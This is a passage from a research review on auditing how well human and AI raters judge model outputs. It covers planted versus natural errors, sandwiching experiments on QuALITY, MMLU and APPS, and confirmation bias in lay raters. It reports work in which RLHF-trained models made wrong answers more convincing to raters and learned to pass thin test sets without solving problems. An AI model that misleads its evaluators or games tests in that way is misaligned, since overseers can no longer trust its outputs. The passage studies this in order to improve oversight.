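An auditor who knows where an error is can check the rater's reason as well as the verdict. One program in the coding set should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before, so it prints too few when two mountains tie. A rater might reject this program, wrongly believing that it sorts the heights from smallest to largest. The verdict counts as right because the program is flawed, but the rater has not found the flaw and would have rejected a working version too.

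Such verdicts seem to be common, at least among AI raters. On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected about 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 92% and identified the first error in 65%. Some of the shortfall comes from doubt about which step counts as the first error. Another model, given both the correct and the flawed solution, agreed with the experts only 74% of the time. This doubt can't explain why GPT-4o trailed Claude by more on identifying errors than on rejecting solutions.

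An argument can reach the right conclusion for bad reasons. For the coding problems, the researchers also had GPT-4 write arguments about whether each program worked. Human programmers found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. This figure can't be used to estimate how often raters reason badly, because in many cases the researchers' prompts had told GPT-4 which side to argue. Reasons are also hard to grade. When a second programmer examined arguments of this kind, their criticism matched the first programmer's only 26% of the time.

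Marking only a rater's verdicts, and not the reasons for them, can raise or lower the rater's confidence score. Suppose a rater judges 60 programs with planted bugs, rejecting 45 and accepting 15. The rater names the planted bug in 30 of the rejections and blames something harmless in the other 15. The rater is highly confident in 24 of the 30 rejections that name the bug and in 5 of the 15 acceptances. The table gives AUROC2 for two levels of confidence in the 15 rejections that blame something harmless.

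| Wrong-reason rejections made with high confidence | AUROC2 if the verdict is enough | AUROC2 if the reason must be right too |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 15 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 15 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If a rater is just as sure of mistaken reasons as of good ones, marking only the verdicts hides that overconfidence. If the rater has real doubts about the bad reasons, marking only the verdicts penalises those doubts. An auditor who marks reasons should also ask how confident the rater is in each reason, since a rater can be sure that a program is broken but unsure why.

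*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies the stricter rule, counting a fault as caught only if the judge names the right document and the right reason. But a rater who doesn't mention the planted error may have found a different, genuine one, so someone has to check the reasons that don't match before marking them wrong. OpenAI's contractors occasionally rated a model's critique as more comprehensive than their own description of the bugs they had inserted.

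Even a model that points to the right place may do so by luck. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gives models two versions of a clinical note, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, when a model called both versions erroneous, it pointed to the relevant sentence in both 38% of the time on average. In those cases, a test with only the faulty notes would have credited the model with finding the error. Including matched correct versions reveals the mistake, and planting errors makes these pairs easy to produce if the original is known to be correct.

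### Planted and natural errors on the same tasks

Evidence is mixed on whether planted errors make a conservative test. OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder for people than the detected ones, but a more recent comparison, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), points the other way. It had 12 AI models review computer chip designs written in a language called Verilog. Forty-two of the designs had a correct version, a version with a bug that a code-writing model had produced by itself, and a version with one planted change, such as a swapped operator. A simulator confirmed which versions worked, so a natural bug could be included without anyone having noticed it.

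The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both conditions (22% and 21%), so a greater tendency to reject code does not explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a planted change alters one visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in model-written code that looks right. The threefold difference is a rough estimate because there were only 42 bugs of each kind, and human reviewers might behave differently. The result probably differs from OpenAI's because the bugs were made and selected differently. Mahmud's planted changes were simple and mechanical, while OpenAI's contractors tried to write bugs that a critic would miss. OpenAI's natural bugs were also ones that a rater had already caught.

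Mahmud also checked the reasons given for all 1,309 correct verdicts on buggy designs in the main set of 114, and 94% named the real defect. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%.

The simulator was sometimes wrong. Six further designs had a "buggy" version that was sound and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. The models accepted these versions in 59 of 72 verdicts. Before Mahmud removed the six designs, those 59 correct verdicts made up half of the apparent misses.

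The most direct comparison of planted and natural errors for a confidence score comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), an audit of a system that answers questions by querying databases. The system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is low. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and also examined the wrong answers that the system gave by itself. If withholding counts as low confidence and everything else as high, the two-level formula gives one AUROC2 value for the planted errors and another for the system's own.

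| | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 89% | 37% | 0.76 |
| Natural errors | 44% | 36% | 0.54 |

The same confidence score looks useful on planted errors but nearly worthless on natural ones. When all its levels are used, it reaches 0.62 on the natural errors. The choice of errors explains much of the difference. Half of the planted errors were of four kinds that the system's automatic checks were built to catch, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and the checks caught all 240. The model rarely queried nonexistent tables on its own. A language model decided which natural answers were wrong, so labeling mistakes may also explain part of the difference.

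Errors planted on purpose can differ in kind from errors made by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told an AI coding agent to break existing software on purpose. They separately asked it to add a feature and kept the cases where it broke something by accident. The deliberate bugs clustered in a few types, while the mix of accidental ones was closer to that in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 55% of the deliberate bugs and 41% of the accidental ones, and GPT-5 had a similar gap, but the weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental ones. The accidental bugs also involved far larger changes, across an average of 4.2 files instead of 1.3, so size may explain the difficulty better than intention does. Fixing a bug is also a different task from judging whether there is one. Collecting accidental bugs is still attractive for auditors because it provides a model's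 own mistakes, with tests to confirm them.

There is some evidence that planted errors can pass for natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) showed experts individual bugs, asked whether each had occurred naturally or been injected by a model, and found no sign that they could reliably tell. But even if each planted bug is realistic, the set can still contain too many of the kinds that raters catch easily.

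Researchers can plant errors in the right mix when a model's natural errors are easy to identify. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an error generator for multiplication problems that reproduced nearly all of a model's own calculation errors, often with high probability. The researchers could check this because multiplication steps are easy to verify. On hard-to-verify work, an auditor would need to know which errors the model makes, including those that raters miss, before planting errors in the same proportions.

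## Raters denied the text or the time: QuALITY, MMLU and APPS

Planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes by itself. Another way to get an answer key is to start with questions that already have trustworthy answers, and give them to raters who cannot work those answers out. The model then makes its own mistakes, and the auditor only has to look up the answers.

### A model between two groups of people

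Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. For example, a model could translate English into French better than people who speak only English but worse than people who speak both languages. The first group tries to get reliable translations from the model without help from the second group, which judges how well the first did only at the end. This imitates a future in which models surpass everyone at the task, except that experts can still find the mistakes.

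Bowman and colleagues turned the untested proposal into an experiment. They illustrate the proposal with Cotra's example of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. In the experiment, they used answer keys instead of experts to score people on multiple-choice questions from two existing benchmarks. They describe this as a relaxation of the design, because stored answers can't show how well an expert would have done with the same model. Each stored answer is also a single letter, so an unusual but defensible choice counts as wrong.

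One benchmark was MMLU, which consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Participants could not search the web for knowledge they lacked. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 words. Each text normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

Five people worked on each benchmark. They answered 100 questions with a language-model chat assistant that often made mistakes, then 100 different questions alone. On QuALITY, the assistant had the passage. For each question, they picked one of four options and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. They answered the questions themselves instead of judging a finished AI output, so their answer replaces the verdict and the confidence rating applies to it.

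### How QuALITY got its answers

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read passages and write questions about them. Three or five other people then read each whole passage without a time limit, answered the questions, and marked any that were ambiguous or unanswerable. The correct answer is the one that more than half of these people, counting the writer, chose. The researchers dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

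To estimate human accuracy, they gave 367 of the surviving questions to three new readers each. The new readers' majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of these questions. On the rest, either the new readers or the key could be wrong. The harder half of the benchmark consists of questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the passage. The new majority disagreed with the key on 10.9% of questions in that half, against 3.0% in the easier half. Hurried raters probably make most of their mistakes on the same hard questions, so the key is least certain on the questions that matter most for an audit of confidence.

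The readers also earned a bonus for each question on which they agreed with the majority, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%. Both rules encourage careful reading but also discourage readers from defending an unpopular interpretation. Even so, this is a good answer key by the standards of hard-to-verify work. It cost $9.10 per question, including the discarded ones, and the people who made it had time to read the full text, which the raters would not.

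### Confidence with and without the assistant

When working alone, one person in each group of five scored far higher than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues excluded these two because they knew too much, or read too fast, to count as non-experts. The figures below are for the remaining four in each group.

| | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with assistant | QuALITY, alone | QuALITY, with assistant |
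|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 75.4% | 48.6% | 76.8% |
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Calibration error (points) | 6 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged over the five confidence levels. The assistant made people more accurate and more confident on both tasks, but it worsened their calibration on MMLU and improved it on QuALITY.

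None of these figures measures metacognitive sensitivity, but we can calculate a rough value for the four people as a group. Bowman and colleagues combined their answers into a weighted vote by multiplying the probabilities that the four people gave to each option. With the assistant, the vote was right on 86 of the 100 QuALITY questions. It reached its maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of those. On MMLU, it was right on 78 of 100 questions, and it reached its maximum confidence on 84 and was right on 81% of those. The two-level formula gives an AUROC2 of 0.56 for QuALITY and 0.57 for MMLU, only slightly better than chance.

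These values are uncertain because they depend on 14 and 22 wrong votes, respectively, and each person's own confidence may have been more informative than the group's. Multiplying probabilities treats the four opinions as independent, but all four people had consulted the same assistant. If it gave them all the same convincing mistake, the vote would be wrong with maximum confidence.

Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every question so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, but note that such feedback isn't available in real oversight. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second. The feedback could still have taught participants how often they were right, so raters who never see the answers might be less well calibrated.

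### Knowing the answer or trusting the assistant

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' study and found that longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to end in a right answer. Bowman and colleagues had thought that people did well by questioning the assistant skilfully, for instance by asking about each option separately and starting new conversations to see whether its answers changed. In the 399 assisted attempts at MMLU questions, people sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. Each extra message went with a 7% drop in the odds of a right answer, and people who restarted the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The same patterns appeared in a replication with a stronger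 model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. The transcripts can't show whether they did, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even among people who questioned the assistant well. But deference could explain the whole improvement. For example, a person might think they know the answer to 46 of 100 questions and be right on 44. Working alone, they would guess on the other 54 and get a quarter of them right, for a total of about 57. With the assistant, they would copy its answer to those 54. The assistant alone was right on 57% of MMLU questions, and if it did equally well on these, the total would rise to about 75. In the experiment, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant.

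An auditor could mistake this person's confidence for a useful warning of the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the person is very sure of the 46 answers they know and moderately sure of the 54 they copied. Of the 75 right answers, 44 have high confidence, and of the 25 wrong ones only 2 do, so AUROC2 is 0.75. That score comes entirely from the person knowing which questions they could answer unaided. They have the same confidence in every copied answer, right or wrong, so AUROC2 on those 54 questions is 0.5. The good score would disappear on work that is entirely beyond the rater.

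An auditor can separate the two abilities by asking raters for an answer and a confidence rating before they see any AI output, then scoring the items they could not answer on their own. The experiment used different questions for the assisted and unassisted conditions, so this comparison cannot be made for individual items.

Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between messages and accuracy on QuALITY, in either the original study or the replication. Their explanation is that nobody could already know the answer to a question about an unfamiliar story, so the strategy wasn't available. People also checked the assistant by asking it for quotations and searching the passage for them. The time limit kept conversations short, so the lack of a pattern doesn't prove that they checked enough, but their confidence was less likely to benefit from what they already knew.

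### Three minutes for an argument, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had participants judge finished outputs, which is closer to what an AI company's raters do. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. The researchers wanted to know whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to notice, so they needed correct answers to check its outputs against, both before and after training.

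The study used 250 questions from QuALITY and 250 programming problems with tests from APPS. For each QuALITY question, it kept two of the four options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it, and a rater had three minutes to decide whether that option was right, with the passage available. The 35 raters were native English speakers with experience of reading tasks. For APPS, the model wrote a program, and one of ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The students could write test cases and run the program on them. Raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice.

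Raters gave a single number, their confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, rather than a verdict and a separate confidence rating. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as acceptance and everything else as rejection. To score metacognitive sensitivity, an auditor would have to convert this number into confidence in the verdict, so that 0% and 100% both become "certain" and 25% and 75% both become "fairly sure". A reply of 50% expresses no verdict but counts as a rejection, so a rater who is unsure about a flawed program gets credit for rejecting it. Having raters choose between "correct" and "flawed" and then rate their confidence avoids this problem.

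The sampling suits an audit well. For 200 of the 250 questions, the researchers chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right both before and after training and cases where it was wrong both times. The other 50 came from cases where the two versions differed. The researchers then reweighted the responses to estimate error rates for ordinary output. An auditor could use the 200 balanced questions to compare raters' confidence on flawed and correct outputs without an uneven mix distorting the comparison.

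The training signal was an automatic stand-in for human approval. For QuALITY, the researchers used two models that predicted human judgments. One had learned from ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. For APPS, the model being trained earned a reward when its code passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

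| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Flawed outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the model's correctness, but it made raters much worse at judging the outputs. Raters tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The highest error rate, 58.5%, is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were correct, these raters must have rejected correct answers more often than flawed ones, which makes d′ negative and the M-ratio useless.

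On QuALITY, raters also accepted more flawed answers with 100% confidence after the training. On APPS, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because raters knew the problems were too hard for anyone to be certain that a program had no bugs.

The researchers warn readers not to treat these confidence figures as true probabilities, because the payments did not reward honest ones. On QuALITY a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. The payments for programs depended on confidence:

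| Stated confidence in the verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% ("unsure") | $2 | $2 |

If p is the chance that the rater's verdict is right, claiming certainty earns 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average, and claiming 75% earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Certainty pays more than 75% whenever p is above 1/6. Raters can always pick the verdict they find more likely, which they give at least an even chance, so a rater who only wanted money would claim certainty every time. On a coin flip, certainty earns $5 on average, 75% earns $3 and "unsure" earns $2. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged the "unsure" reply.

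Many raters used 75%, so they evidently did not always choose the rating that would earn them the most. AUROC2 would still be somewhat meaningful, because it depends only on the order of the ratings. But the payments encouraged raters to give the same rating for different levels of doubt, and some raters may have responded to this incentive more than others. An auditor should use a proper scoring rule, which pays raters the most on average when they report their actual belief.

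In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the models that scored the QuALITY answers during training never saw the passages. The software also cut the trained model's passages so severely that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Training on such examples can teach a model to sound right without making it more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model for the general-preference version, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

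They did not repeat the human part of the study. The raters had the passage, and the correct answers came from Pang's untimed readers, so the fault does not affect the answer key, and the design is still a sound way to get correctness labels. But the results are weaker evidence about ordinary AI work, because many of the flawed QuALITY answers came from a model that had learned to argue about passages it had mostly not seen.

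### Unit tests as an answer key

Wen and colleagues judged the programs by the rule that *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) calls "strict accuracy", under which a program is correct only if it gives the expected output on every test. APPS has about 34 tests per problem on average, whereas raters in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. The auditor's advantage was mostly a larger and harder set of tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

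Even 34 tests can miss a bug. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported that APPS had many false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass every test. The paper's own dataset, CodeContests, started with a false positive rate of 62%. Adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the rate to 4%. Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the CodeContests tests on solutions the dataset lists as correct, and some of these solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some problems allow several correct outputs but have tests that accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's own rules.

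*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on problems like those in APPS. The researchers examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site, and that had passed its official tests. An AI coding agent wrote new tests after seeing only the problem and one correct solution. The researchers counted a program as buggy only if it failed on an input the problem allows and independent solutions agreed on what the output should be. One agent's tests exposed 589 buggy programs (2.9%), and five agents' tests together exposed 906 (4.4%). The true number could be higher. The researchers withdrew 125 bug findings because a larger group of solutions agreed with the program's output. Of these, 123 concerned a single problem, which shows that one mistake in a reference answer can affect many items.

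Other checks give similar or somewhat higher figures. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found only 4 bad repairs among 216 that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and cites a false positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. *CodeAssay* (2026) repaired its benchmark's tests and problem descriptions and regraded the same programs, which changed 170 of 1,890 correctness labels (9.0%). Of those 170 programs, 83 lost their pass and 87 gained one.

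Tests for larger software projects are even less reliable. According to *TestJack* (2026), about one in three AI agent runs that passed recent coding benchmarks violated the task's requirements. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Engineers identified overly weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the company's AI-assisted review.

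Weak tests can penalise the best raters by labeling faulty programs correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 195 cases in which AI reviewers had rejected programs labeled correct and proposed a fix. In 117 of them, the fixed program and the original behaved differently on some generated input. Where both gave an output on a valid input, the written requirement usually supported the fix, which means the reviewer had rightly rejected a mislabeled program.

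Even a few such cases can noticeably lower a confidence score. Suppose a rater gives 80 right verdicts, 60 of them with high confidence, and 20 wrong ones, 8 of them with high confidence, for an AUROC2 of 0.68. If five of the confident right verdicts are rejections of buggy programs that passed the tests, they count as wrong under the answer key and AUROC2 falls to 0.61.

Another weakness of Wen and colleagues' study is that the two tests used to reward the model in training were also among those used to judge whether its programs were correct. A model that learns to pass tests without solving the problem is more likely to write incorrect programs that also pass the rest of a thin test set. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the training tests separate from the answer-key tests, and by having agents like those of Xie and colleagues attack the programs that pass.

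### Short of time or short of understanding

Time limits make it easy to find an answer key, because similar people can answer the questions properly when given longer. But raters often misjudge hard-to-verify work because they don't understand it. A time-limited experiment is informative about that work only if hurried raters make mistakes similar to those of raters who lack understanding, and are as confident in them.

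There are reasons to think they do. In both situations, raters can't check everything and have to rely partly on how convincing the output is. Raters on QuALITY believed invented statistics and selective quotations, and Bowman and colleagues saw people on MMLU accept confident-sounding false claims because they knew too little to challenge them. Lack of time is also a problem in its own right. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe the weakness of people who supervise AI as "situational rather than just competence-based", since even a knowledgeable person may not have time to specify and check a large piece of work.

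Their study is a recent example of sandwiching without a time limit. A non-expert asks for a website in a sentence or so, such as a platform for sharing recipes, and the model has to write a full requirements document. The model asks multiple-choice and ranking questions, and the user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. In place of an expert, the researchers use a checklist of requirements they derived from a real website, and the score is the share of these that the document satisfies. In 37 test cases, GPT-5's documents scored 0.67 with this method and 0.50 after an ordinary conversation.

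The checklist is useful to an auditor because it supplies dozens of separate answers about one long document. However, a language model simulated most of the users, playing a non-expert even though its instructions contained the intended requirements. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against real users, but a model that pretends not to know something can't show how sure a person who really doesn't know it would be. The experiment also scored documents rather than verdicts about them, so a confidence audit would have to ask people which requirements they thought the document met.

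The main argument against the assumption is that hurried people know what they have missed. Someone who has read a fifth of a story knows they haven't read the rest and can lower their confidence accordingly, but someone who misunderstands a legal rule may not realize it. Bowman and colleagues' figures fit this. Alone, people short of time on QuALITY were underconfident by about 11 points, while people short of knowledge on MMLU were underconfident by only 3. With the assistant, the MMLU group became overconfident by about 5 points, and the QuALITY group stayed slightly underconfident. This is weak evidence, because each group had only four people and the questions differed, but it suggests that time-limited experiments could make raters look more cautious than they would be on work they don't understand.

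Hurried raters can also check parts of an output. With a keyword search, they can find out in seconds whether a quotation is in the story. A person without the relevant training may be unable to use the evidence even when it is on the screen. Even raters who have time can fail, like the doctoral students who missed many false claims in their own fields.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their raters' ability, and suggest testing more and less capable people. To test whether a time limit can simulate a lack of expertise, researchers could give the same outputs to experts and non-experts, with a short time limit for half of each group and a generous one for the rest. They would then compare hurried experts with unhurried non-experts, choosing the time limit so that both groups were right equally often. If the two groups had a similar AUROC2 and were confidently wrong about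 the same outputs, auditors could use hurried experts in place of non-experts.

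## Lay raters on expert-written questions in law, surgery and Lojban

In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave raters plenty of time and access to the open web, but chose subjects that few of them knew. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, the constructed language that also appears in FindTheFlaws, with 12 on each subject. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48.

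### Answers that raters could not look up

The law and surgery questions came from a preparation book for the American bar exam and a surgery textbook. Recchia and colleagues kept the correct option and one wrong option from each question. A rater who found the original question online could have copied the published answer, and their confidence would have shown only how sure they were that they had found the right page. The researchers therefore reworded the questions, added irrelevant details, and checked that Google searches for the new versions did not bring up the originals.

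Changing a question can also change its answer. Whether a court admits a statement as evidence may depend on a single fact about who made it and when, so a detail added as padding could matter. Experts in each subject reviewed the altered questions and adjusted them where necessary, so that each still had one clearly correct answer. For Lojban, one expert wrote the questions and another validated them. Each question gives an English sentence and two similar Lojban translations that differ in a way likely to confuse a beginner.

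GPT-4's mistakes were real rather than planted. The researchers asked the model each question five times, took the majority answer, and selected questions so that the model was right on nine of the 12 in each subject. The correct option was "A" exactly half the time, both where GPT-4 was right and where it was wrong, so raters gained no advantage by favoring one letter.

### One question, three ratings

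In one Lojban question, raters judge which of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" is better. The translations are identical except that one uses *klaku* and the other *krixa*. Raters first move a slider to show how likely each translation is to be correct. Someone who knows no Lojban would leave it at 50%.

The rater then reads GPT-4's answer, which gives the *klaku* version as correct on the grounds that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". According to the instructions, the model's answers are correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The rater moves the slider again, perhaps to 70% for *klaku*.

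Raters then research the question for about 20 minutes, with their screens recorded and AI tools forbidden. In one recording, the participant searched for both words together and found a dictionary that defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. A rater who found this page might give a final rating of 90%. The three ratings separate what the rater believed at the start from what the model's answer and the research each added.

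Half of the raters also received six research questions from GPT-4, such as "What is the exact translation of 'klaku' in Lojban?", to help them check its answer. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

Raters earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for the full set. The last 39 to take part could also earn $15 for each correct answer. Because this bonus paid nothing extra for confident answers, it gave raters less reason to exaggerate their certainty than Wen and colleagues' payments did.

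Most raters lacked the relevant knowledge. Of the 116 participants, including a small group who worked without AI answers, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, and three had learned a constructed language. Before the raters saw GPT-4's answers, their average ratings corresponded to a probability of only about 54% on the correct option.

### No more accurate than copying

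A rater who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. The group with only the model's answers averaged 74%, and the group that also had the research questions averaged 73%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The raters may still have had some ability to recognise mistakes, despite these scores. Suppose a rater catches three of the 12 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects four of the 36 correct ones. The rater scores 35 out of 48, or 73%, slightly worse than copying. But the rater has rejected 25% of the wrong answers and only 11% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. When a model is usually right, a rater has to be quite good at telling right answers from wrong ones before overruling it improves the score.

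Ten other people answered the same questions using only web searches. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two got 50% and 58%. A sample of ten is weak evidence, but these results suggest that seeing the model's answer moved both good and bad researchers' scores towards the model's own accuracy.

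### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues used log-odds to measure changes in raters' confidence. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the rater gives an option, so they are 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. Raters' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Among raters without the research questions, confidence had risen by 0.72 log-odds less for wrong answers than for right ones by the end.

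The size of the rise for wrong answers follows from another of the study's figures. In the same group, the log-odds on the *correct* option rose by 1.17 on average over all 48 questions. If W is the rise in confidence in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, the rise when it was right is W + 0.72. Moving towards a wrong answer means moving away from the correct one, so:

1.17 = 0.75 × (W + 0.72) − 0.25 × W

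This gives W ≈ 1.26, enough to take someone from 50% to 78%. The rise for right answers was about 1.98, enough to go from 50% to 88%.

A rater's metacognitive sensitivity, measured here by AUROC2, can improve even as their confidence in wrong answers rises, so an auditor needs to know about both changes. For example, an imaginary rater reads GPT-4's answers and accepts all 48 with 70% confidence, which gives an AUROC2 of 0.5. Research then raises their confidence to 88% in every right answer and 78% in every wrong one, which gives a perfect AUROC2 of 1. A company that acted only on verdicts with at least 75% confidence would use none of this rater's verdicts before the research and all 48 afterwards, including the 12 wrong ones. Real ratings overlap, so no cut-off would separate right answers from wrong ones this neatly.

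The raters' explanations suggest how this happened. Many took finding nothing against GPT-4's answer as evidence for it. On a question about hearsay (a statement made outside court and offered as proof), one rater wrongly concluded that the evidence was admissible and wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs.

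Some of these increases would be reasonable even for an unbiased rater. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, a rater's confidence should rise from 75% to 80% if they find no contradiction and drop to 33% if they find one. Raters should therefore become more confident in most of the wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers should still fall, to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% = 66%. With other figures too, research that is at all informative lowers raters' average confidence in wrong answers if they weigh it correctly, but in the experiment that average rose.

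That is good evidence of a bias, but other explanations are possible. The raters knew only that GPT-4 was right "most of the time", so some may have trusted it too little at first and trusted it more later. The 12 wrong answers may also have been unusually hard to refute with a web search.

Research on news has found a similar effect. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent articles and encouraged a random half to search online first. The searchers were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. In a second experiment, people judged one false article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to "true", while 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false". The mechanism may be different, because the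 effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, whereas *Confirmation Bias* describes raters who found nothing they recognised as a contradiction.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) also found uneven changes in confidence among people who diagnosed themselves with AI help. They became more confident when the AI agreed with their diagnosis, but hardly less confident when it disagreed, even though many then changed their diagnosis.

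Raters' confidence is worth recording both before and after they research a question. With only the final rating, an auditor can't tell whether the research made their confidence more informative or just higher.

### When the model changes its answer

A smaller preliminary experiment shows how a correctness label can fail even when the answer key is right. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions in similar subjects while chatting with GPT-3.5, without web access. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both options scored 73%.

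Each person had one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly in the researchers' earlier test. People got this question right in 72 of 192 cases. But in 20 of those 72, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation and stuck to it. An auditor who used the earlier test to label the model's output as wrong would have credited these people with catching a mistake they never saw. Showing everyone the same stored answer, as the main experiment did, removes this problem. With a live model, the auditor has to compare the answer key with what the model told each rater.

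The preliminary experiment also shows that raters can appear to have good judgment when they are blindly trusting the model. People who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but they had a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the correct answers. The researchers attribute this to the other group's greater trust in the model, which was usually right.

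### Twelve wrong answers shared by everyone

In the main experiment, 106 raters each gave final ratings on 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, three in each subject. The resulting 1,272 ratings show how raters respond to only 12 mistakes. If one of the surgery answers is very persuasive, all 106 raters could believe it. Recruiting another thousand raters would measure the effect of that answer more precisely but wouldn't add any new kinds of error.

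The log-odds on the correct option varied much more between questions than between raters. In the researchers' statistical model, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between raters, so the variance between questions was almost nine times as large. Part of the variation between questions reflects whether GPT-4's answer was right.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often raters accept a model's wrong answers. On average they accept half, but the share varies between answers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If k is the number of different wrong answers and N is the total number of ratings of them, the standard error of the estimate, ignoring differences between raters, is:

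standard error = √(0.25² ÷ k + (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25²) ÷ N)

More raters reduce only the part that contains N.

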